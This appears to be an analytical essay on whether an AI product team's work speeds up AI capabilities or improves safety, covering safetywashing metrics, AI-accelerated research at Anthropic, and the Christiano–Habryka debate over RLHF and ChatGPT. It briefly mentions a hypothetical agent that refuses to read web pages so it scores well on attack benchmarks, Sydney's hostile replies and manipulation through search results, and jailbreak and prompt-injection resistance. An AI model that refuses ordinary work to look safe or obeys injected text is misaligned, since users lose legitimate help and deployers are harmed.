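The team's work on failed runs counts mostly as a capability gain, because reliability is itself a capability for agents. The team has a better claim to a safety gain if it makes the agent's confidence a more useful warning of failure, since the Princeton tests found that even very accurate agents can be poor at signaling when they will fail.

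In tests of robustness, Ren and colleagues found that scores on fixed sets of tricky questions rose with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not. A team that hardens its agent against deliberate hijacking is therefore less likely to be making an improvement that the next model would have brought anyway.

Usability is the hardest of the three properties to test. Customer satisfaction partly reflects how capable the model is, as Chatbot Arena votes do. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency because they found no well-established benchmarks for it. So the team would have to create its own measure, for example by planting mistakes in the agent's work and counting how many its users catch with the old and new interfaces.

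Product teams do have one advantage over researchers who compare models from different companies. They can keep the model the same and change only the software around it. If a new model and new safeguards arrive together, the team can test all four combinations. Suppose these are the shares of attacks that succeed:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 6% |
| New model | 5% | 2% |

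The full update cuts successful attacks by 6 percentage points. The new model alone would have cut them by 3 points, and the safeguards account for the other 3. The team should also check how many ordinary tasks the agent completes in each case, because an agent that refuses to read web pages would do very well against malicious ones. Of the 40 benchmarks in the 2026 review, 24 measure only safety, so they would not show a drop in completed tasks.

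### Does a high correlation make a measure worthless?

A property can correlate strongly with capability and still be important. Accuracy, for example, is a plain measure of capability, but it matters a great deal in an agent that gives medical advice. Ren and colleagues conclude only that if a safety property improves as models get bigger, researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain or get worse. Their argument is about neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem gets compared with its importance.

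A rank correlation between capability and safety scores shows whether they rise together, but not how much safety improves as capability grows. If five increasingly capable models score 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5 on a safety test, the correlation is 100%, even though scaling is hardly solving the problem. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at the slope, and consider a measure most open to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high. Even if scaling will eventually solve a problem, that problem may do serious harm first. A fix that the next model makes redundant after six months still protects customers until then, though it probably does little about long-term risk.

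The correlations also do not show what caused the improvement. The companies that train the most capable models may spend the most on safety training. In that case, a safety score could rise with capability only because of that training, and it might stop rising if the companies relied on scaling alone.

A low correlation with capability does not prove that a safety test is valuable either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test graded by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. A low correlation also does not prove that a problem is neglected. Resistance to prompt injection does not come automatically with capability, but customers want it and companies pay people to work on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more likely to be neglected when working on it does not suit short-term corporate incentives. The coding-agent team's hardening work could therefore have a large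 differential gain but a small counterfactual effect, if another well-paid team would have done the same work a month later.

### Who will use it?

Measuring a model before and after a change doesn't show how people will use the improvement. For this reason, Andrew Critch argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical advance can be called safe in itself. An obedient AI can help a user build a dangerous one, and a truthful AI can answer questions about how to build an unsafe system. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers improve it faster.

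Critch also argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until very powerful AI arrives, because companies quickly use any better way of making a system do what people want, both to ship products and to build tools for their own developers. But he thinks faster progress could also make people safer by avoiding an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that a later system could suddenly exploit, and he was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4. He advises working out who will receive a piece of research and what they will do with it.

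Some readers replied that certain technical work is reliably good. One cited tests for dangerous capabilities and public demonstrations that people can strip a model's safeguards, saying that both make the field take safety more seriously. Another answered that this depends on publication, because a shady private company that kept the same findings to itself could use them to get around the safeguards. This answer supports Critch, since it implies that the value of the work depends on who has it.

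Another reader suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of obedience. Critch shared the goal, but replied that nobody can check whether purely technical research will serve it unless they consider how individuals, businesses and governments will use the results.

A stronger objection, from one reader, is that it could make sense to work on obedience without worrying about its uses if AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody can specify its goals properly than because it obeys the wrong people. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% from loss of control and 2% from misuse. Obedience research that cuts the first by a tenth and raises the second by half lowers the total from 22% to 21%, if the two simply add up. With the starting risks reversed, the same research raises the total from 22% to 31.8%. On this view, Critch's argument depends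 on particular beliefs about AI, and people with different beliefs need not have made a logical mistake.

This objection shows that Critch's social model need not be detailed if one danger is far larger than the other, but estimating the risk from misuse still requires such a model. Another reader accepted that alignment research can always serve other ends, but warned against using this as an excuse to do none. He thought the practical task was to find work that helps alignment more than capability, and expected optimists to do too much and cautious people too little.

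Product engineers may find Critch's question easier to answer than researchers do, since they know who their customers are. The answer can still be uncomfortable, because hardening the coding agent against hijacking protects whoever is giving it instructions, including criminals.

### Judging work by its aim

AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that people can sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024), he argues that alignment and capability are useful descriptions of AI systems but poor labels for research. Good research often has consequences nobody foresaw. Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that apply to all living things, and Ngo expects discoveries about neural networks to be similarly hard to confine to one purpose. For instance, methods that help people catch a model's mistakes can also produce better training data.

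Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is extremely difficult may regard most current research as useless or harmful, while others defend the same projects. Two people could therefore agree that an update adds 8 points of capability and 10 points of safety and still disagree about whether to release it.

Ngo also thinks most machine-learning research belongs in neither category. He calls it applications research because it improves performance in a fairly narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far. Much product work fits this description. Coding agents are harder to classify because AI companies also write code.

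Ngo recommends looking at two features of the work rather than predicting its effects. He favours research on the worst things a model might do over research on average performance, and research on what happens inside a model over research on its outward behaviour. He compares the first preference to computer security, which suffers in practice unless it is some team's main priority, even though ideally all software engineers would build secure systems. By these criteria, hardening the agent looks better than reducing ordinary failed runs, though neither does much to explain how the model works.

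A reviewer of Ngo's post suggested replacing his worst-case criterion with a distinction between "fragile" and "robust" methods. Fragile methods work when people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, while robust methods are for situations where even one failure is too many. Most product engineering depends on fragile methods, since teams release a feature, watch what goes wrong and repair it.

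*What just happened?*, a more recent post by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, goes further and gives up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry. The post argues that people can nearly always imagine some alternative future in which their work helps, especially when money and prestige push them towards it. It compares claims about differential impact to a promise to invest in a stock-market bubble and sell just before it bursts. As one safeguard, it recommends choosing as if many other people would make the same choice.

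This is a problem for Hendrycks and Mazeika's test because the default exchange rate is an estimate. In the earlier example, a team that wanted a good result could pick a rate of 0.8 and report a gain of 3.6, while a critic could pick 1.3 and report a loss. The team could reduce the temptation by writing down its expected rate, metrics and list of models before running the tests. Wang and colleagues did something similar at each stage of their study, but they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all their analyses as exploratory.

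## How product work speeds up AI development

The team might hasten more powerful AI in ways other than adding capability to the coding agent. Its work brings in revenue, which pays for computing power, and produces usage records that can train later models. Software that serves customers faster can also speed up training. Better tools around a model get more out of it without retraining, and the company's own researchers use the finished agent to build its successor. The evidence is strongest for revenue and AI's help with research, and weaker for usage data, shared software and tools, partly because companies publish little about them.

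### From sales to computing power

A customer whose runs keep failing may cancel. If the team fixes the failures and the customer stays, the company can use the customer's fee to pay for the computers that serve them and spend the rest on more computing power for research. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Anthropic's filings for a stock-market listing show where its money goes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives these figures, of which the last row is the outlet's own estimate:

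| Billions of dollars | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total spending on compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Part spent on serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Part spent on training, research and internal use (minimum) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the compute budget in 2026, up from about half in 2025.

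Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Over the first nine months of the year, its revenue was $33.2 billion, or 96% of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses, which included $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure (CNN Chile, *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*). Customers therefore covered nearly all of the company's operating costs, and it holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost as much as investors have ever put in.

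Anthropic relies more on investors to pay for the computers it has yet to receive. It has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about half due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. Investors probably wouldn't pay that much if Anthropic's products didn't sell.

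OpenAI depends more on outside money than Anthropic does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites an unnamed source for third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Sales therefore covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's costs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months. The comparison with Anthropic is rough because the two companies have counted revenue differently.

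One team's contribution is hard to judge from these totals. If a more dependable agent had raised Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 1%, the company would have earned another $170 million. In the first half of the year, it kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying serving costs, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, it would have had about $112 million more to spend, or a little over 1% of its compute bill for the quarter. But if those customers would otherwise have bought OpenAI's agent, much of the money would have gone to a frontier company anyway, and the industry as a whole would have gained much less.

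More customers can also slow research temporarily. Anthropic says demand exceeds its available compute, which it manages as one pool for training, research and serving, so a new customer may use computers that researchers wanted. The company can rent more at short notice, and spent $5.0 billion doing so in the third quarter, but this costs significantly more. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A product that succeeds this quarter may therefore help research more next year than it does now.

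In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop mathematically. Greater capability raises a company's revenue, revenue buys compute and data, and those raise capability again. They say such effects are "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of a single firm. Company accounts support this claim but do not show how much progress an extra dollar buys.

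### Learning from users

Usage data can help train later models if a company records what users did with the outputs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described such a system in September 2025. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Cursor used these reactions for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to repeat actions that earn a reward.

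In a simplified version of the scheme, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and nothing when it stays silent. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor needed users' reactions to the current version of the model, and it had plenty because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. It could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

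The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old and new models had the same number of chances to make suggestions, users accepted only about 1% more from the new one (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the change could therefore have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected, rather than from predicting better ones. Fewer unwanted suggestions make the editor more pleasant to use, but this result is weak evidence that usage data speeds up progress towards much more capable AI.

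A coding agent's records could have a larger effect because they contain whole tasks, including the user's corrections and test results, which could teach a model more than a single accepted edit. The team's work on failed runs would also help, because a crash caused by a faulty server is not useful evidence about the model's decisions. Cunningham and colleagues include a data loop in their model, but they cite researchers who disagree about whether a shortage of good data will hold AI back.

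Companies also can't train on everything they record. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, it asked individual users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but the change did not cover customers on its commercial terms. The Cursor case shows that product use can improve a deployed model within hours, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for the general capabilities of a frontier model.

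### The same software serves and trains

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of outputs, because the model attempts each task many times. Producing these attempts is much the same job as answering customers, so developers can often use the same software for both.

The documentation for OpenRLHF, an open-source training system, says that generating outputs takes about 80% of training time. OpenRLHF does this with vLLM, a program that companies also use to serve models to customers. If generation takes a share f of the time and an engineer makes it s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

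1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When generation takes up 80% of training time, doubling its speed makes training 1.67 times faster, and increasing its speed by 25% makes training 1.19 times faster. Even instant generation would make training only five times faster, because the other 20% of the work would remain.

Some serving improvements won't help training this much. Chat users want the first words quickly, while training runs depend on getting the most output per chip and may have to wait for their longest attempt. Routing requests to a nearby data centre therefore helps chat users but not training. A faster program for the model's basic calculations helps both, though these gains may soon reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if such a program already runs at 50% of the chip's potential, further work can at most double its speed.

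Efficient serving can also free computers for research without changing the training software. Serving Anthropic's paying customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. If the same work had needed 20% less compute, the company could have moved $476 million to research, adding 8% to the amount already there. Some of the freed compute would probably have gone to serving customers who were waiting for capacity.

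More reliable software helps with experiments as well as final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on final runs in 2024, and the rest on experiments that did not directly produce a released model. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run models for research. Serving software could speed up frontier training, but without that data outsiders cannot tell how much it does.

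### Getting more out of the same model

Engineers can raise what an existing model achieves by giving it tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code, and by improving the scaffold, the surrounding program that divides up the task and feeds results back to the model. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to compare such gains with the gains from larger training runs in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is

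training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement ÷ training compute actually used

For example, if ten times more training compute normally adds 10 points to a test score, a new scaffold that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5. It raises the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would.

Davidson and colleagues studied tools, scaffolds, prompting, methods for choosing among several answers, and extra training on selected data. Most of these improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. They usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On these figures, a small product team could match the effect of a far more expensive training run, at least on the task it was working on.

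The results are now mainly of historical interest. They came from experiments on older models, and developers have since trained models to do some of what the scaffolds once supplied, such as reasoning step by step before they answer. Each gain also applied to particular tasks, so multiplying several together would not give a valid total.

More recent results are mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that changing the scaffold altered scores on one software benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Small changes around a model can also make it perform worse, as when Anthropic's short-answer instruction lowered its coding agent's score on one evaluation by 3%. But in early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how long a task the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex could complete, and found no significant advantage over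 its own simpler scaffolds.

These findings are compatible if a poor scaffold wastes much of a model's ability but polishing a competent scaffold adds little. In that case, the coding-agent team would speed up AI development most by fixing serious faults, and each later refinement would have less effect. The recent test results were not converted into equivalent training compute, so they do not show whether the large gains of 2023 still exist.

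### Coding agents in AI research

Product work speeds up AI development most directly when a company's own staff use the agents it builds. A researcher with an idea for training a better model has to write code, run an experiment and interpret the result. An agent that does more of this work lets the researcher try more ideas, and a model trained using the successful ones can power a better agent.

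Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. It also says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Neither figure measures how much faster the research went.

A post by Kwa, a METR researcher, and the discussion below it distinguish writing more code from making more progress. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and reading results. If each project needs both in fixed proportions, instant coding would at most double the number of projects she finishes. If she produces five times as much code, most of the extra code must be for something other than more projects of the same kind, perhaps for testing ideas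 that were not worth the trouble before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

METR has also run controlled trials with software developers. In the first, published in 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

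That result no longer describes current tools. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while new participants took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. But some developers had refused to work without AI or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger and decided to change the experiment.

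The first trial's mistaken self-assessments are a reason to be careful with surveys of AI companies' staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) said a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and people's difficulty judging how much AI helps them.

METR's later work inside Anthropic gives stronger evidence of acceleration. Its researchers studied the company's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute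 as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company's overall pace changed much less. Both can be true because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Inflated self-reports could also explain some of the gap.

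Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements and that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

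Other estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is much less obvious from released models alone, because some of the newest data come from models that Anthropic has kept for internal use.

If an unreleased model accounts for most of the speedup in AI research, the customer-facing product may contribute little. The product team still contributes if researchers use that model through the team's agent, because every fix to the agent then helps them too. Other AI companies may also buy the product for their own research. No published figure separates the effect of the agent's software from that of the model inside it.

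Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or the company must expect it to be. In either case, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

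Days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. In its prospectus, the company also warns investors that using AI to speed up its research may make models improve too fast for its safety work to keep up, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

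### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use that term for progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires each improvement to cause enough further improvement to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

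Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. On one simple measure, reaching the level of GPT-2 took 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The strength of this loop is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability

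Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research, for instance, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three terms is above 1, but fades if the product is below 1 unless people keep adding researchers or compute.

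Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched. They conclude that progress is probably not sustaining itself yet, though the effect seems to be growing.

A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal. Taking 9% and 15% at face value, its strength is about 0.6. An initial improvement of 1 unit then leads to another 0.6, which leads to 0.36, and so on:

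1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

In this simplified calculation, anything outside the loop that speeds up research, including a better coding product, eventually has two and a half times its direct effect.

The 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be. But the paper appeared in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's internal models, which suggest a stronger effect. Given these problems, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

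How much AI speeds up research depends largely on whether another part of the research becomes a bottleneck. If training requires two equally expensive procedures and AI makes only one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and no further improvement to that procedure can bring it below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". A shortage of human judgement, data or compute for experiments could limit progress in a similar way. METR said it saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress at Anthropic, but the redactions make this hard for outsiders to assess.

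Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at tasks with a clear score, such as making training code run faster, but more slowly at tasks where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate capabilities that help with AI research from broader capabilities that matter to the economy. A product team that improves customer-service replies may add a lot of economic value but, apart from bringing in money, contribute almost nothing to AI research.

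### Which product tasks feed which channels

The table below roughly sorts common tasks at a company that both sells AI products and trains frontier models. The entries are judgements about likely effects, since no study has measured most of them.

| Task | Revenue | Usage data | Shared software | Tools and scaffolds | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing failed runs in a coding agent | High | Some | Little | High | High |
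| Making model serving faster and cheaper | High | Little | High | Little | Some |
| Recording users' corrections for training | Little | High | None | None | Little |
| Adding code search or memory to an agent | High | Some | None | High | High |
| Hardening an agent against prompt injection | Some | Little | None | Little | Some |
| Showing users a clear record of actions | Some | Little | None | Little | Little |
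| Improving billing or translating menus | Some | None | None | None | None |
| Closing accounts that criminals use | None or negative | None | None | None | None |
| Deleting customer data on request | Little | Negative | None | None | None |

Hardening is rated "some" for AI research because a company can let a more secure agent work unsupervised for longer, on the company's own code as well as its customers'. The parts of the interface work have different effects. Removing permission requests may let researchers get more done, while a clear record of actions mostly helps them check the results.

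Almost anything that makes a product worth buying increases revenue, so few product tasks do nothing to speed up AI development. Closing criminals' accounts comes closest, since it usually costs the company money. Deleting data on request may reassure customers, but it also removes training data. Billing and translation bring in sales without directly helping anyone build a better model.

How much product work speeds up AI development can depend more on the employer than on the task. Suppose a company sells scheduling software to hospitals and trains no models. If it earns $10 million a year and pays 10% of that to a frontier company for access to a model, its engineers' work provides $1 million a year for the frontier company's serving costs and research. If it instead runs a freely available model on its own servers, it pays the frontier company nothing.

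## The dispute over how much RLHF and ChatGPT sped up AI

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is probably the AI product that people most often accuse of speeding up the field. It relied partly on RLHF, a technique that safety researchers had helped develop. In early 2023 one of them, Paul Christiano, defended that work in a public exchange with critics, and both sides roughly estimated how much it had sped up progress.

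### From text predictor to assistant

A language model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, mainly continues the text it receives. Someone who typed in a question might get an answer, or might get more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

With InstructGPT, published in 2022, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and the models learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score r. In the standard form of this method, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

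1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. Finally, the language model produced its own responses, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards those with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model was more likely to do what the person had asked, although it didn't know more than the larger one. For a company, this meant that a model over 100 times smaller could please customers more. The comparison covers the whole training procedure, so it does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitation.

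OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a conversational sibling of InstructGPT and let people use it for free during a "research preview". ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, according to *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a journal article about the hype around the chatbot.

### What RLHF added to ChatGPT

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he considered the objection that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and companies could fix many obvious problems in cruder ways.

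Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3, but he gave more weight to how OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Ordinary users could talk to it directly, while earlier models had mostly reached developers through an API, and many people who tried it had not noticed how good language models had become. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT was also free.

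Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough test of how much RLHF improves a model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated responses, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. However, the two models may have differed in their training data as well. Some people also count imitating highly rated responses as a kind of RLHF, in which case the test compares two versions of the technique.

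In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had built it on an OpenAI model without OpenAI's RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, the case showed that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Bing also fed search results to its model, which gave users a way to manipulate it that ordinary tests did not cover.

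These two tests measured different things. RLHF might improve the average answer only slightly and still prevent many embarrassing ones, which matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen made a similar point in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023). He thought AI would still be getting minor mentions deep inside the newspaper if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its release in 2016. He seems right that ChatGPT's better behavior mattered, but that doesn't show that only RLHF could have produced it.

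### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, and the two then discussed it in detail in the comments.

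Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting much of what large technology companies spend internally. He thought this might vary by about 50% depending on market conditions and which products succeeded, and he attributed about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of the products' share to be responsible for $10 billion of investment, which he thought plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

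Christiano objected that if you credit ChatGPT with this much, and GPT-3, good chips, Google's decisions and everything else with similar amounts, the effects add up to far more than the total variation. He later noticed that this objection was too strict. When influences are independent, you add their variances rather than their sizes. A hundred independent influences that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion, because √100 × 10 = 100.

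After Christiano saw how broadly Habryka had defined investment, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised it by $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. By then they mainly disagreed about how much that money had sped up AI.

| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
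| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or less than 1 if it lasts a single year |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano estimated that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, but called this a wild guess. Over four years, a 0.3% speedup comes to about four days. He thought he might have been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. His estimate covers his work on training language models as well as RLHF, and he thought there was a better argument that safety researchers had done harm through work on language models than through RLHF.

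Habryka estimated a larger speedup from the same $10 billion because he thought much of it would go to companies trying directly to build very powerful AI, so it would count for three to five times as much as the average dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies. When he read that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users faster than any previous consumer application, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

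A simple calculation shows how sensitive such figures are. Suppose investment grows by a fraction g every year, and a product permanently raises it by a fraction x without changing the growth rate. Investment then reaches any given level earlier by

ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) years

With investment doubling every year (g = 1), a 5% rise saves 3.7 weeks. With investment growing by 25% a year, the same rise saves 11.4 weeks, because the industry would otherwise have taken longer to reach the higher level. Both figures are upper estimates in one respect, because they assume that progress depends only on investment.

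The estimate depends just as much on total investment, so people who accept the $10 billion figure for ChatGPT can defend a speedup of either a few weeks or a few months. One commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. He calculated that for each large company to spend $50 billion, with average pay of $300,000 and two dollars of capital for every dollar of pay, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. He guessed that the major companies would together spend about $50 billion in 2023. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then raise investment by 20%, which would speed up AI by almost 14 weeks if investment doubled every year.

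### What later investment can tell us

The commenter also doubted that companies could spend so much capital so quickly. That doubt looks weak now, since Anthropic alone has been taking less than five months to spend $10 billion on compute and infrastructure.

This growth could support either side. If ChatGPT caused even 2% of Anthropic's spending commitments, that alone comes to nearly $18 billion, and Habryka's figure was too low. But when spending grows this fast, a given percentage increase brings it forward by less time. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier. At that rate, a 5% increase brings spending forward by only 13 days.

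Investment totals also don't show what investors would have done without ChatGPT. Many invested after seeing later models and coding agents, some of which might have arrived at about the same time anyway. Christiano thought ChatGPT mattered because people had underestimated language models, and that they would probably have noticed their mistake by the time GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by at most that long, and powerful AI by less, because progress depends on more than money. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would then be too high, unless the race had other effects.

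ChatGPT gave GPT-4 an audience of millions before its release. Without the chatbot, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 mainly to developers, as it had done with GPT-3, and the public might have taken longer to notice. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) credits RLHF with a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch, and ChatGPT with helping to start a furious race to build superhuman AI. The race has happened, but how much later it would have started without ChatGPT is still a guess, and the larger sums spent on AI since 2023 have done little to improve that guess.

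### If somebody else would have done it

Christiano's defence also relied on replaceability, the idea that if one person declines a job, another will do it. This is one of the main arguments that product engineering has a neutral effect on long-term risk. If customers will pay for an agent that fails less often, some company will hire people to build one. The work will get done even if a particular engineer refuses, so an engineer who accepts does no harm.

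The conclusion depends on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was confident that somebody would have done so eventually. He noted that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and expected that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and worked at the same company. The only leading lab outside OpenAI that he could think of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He also complained that some people had called their RLHF work replaceable when critics raised its harms, but had claimed at other times that it might not have happened without them.

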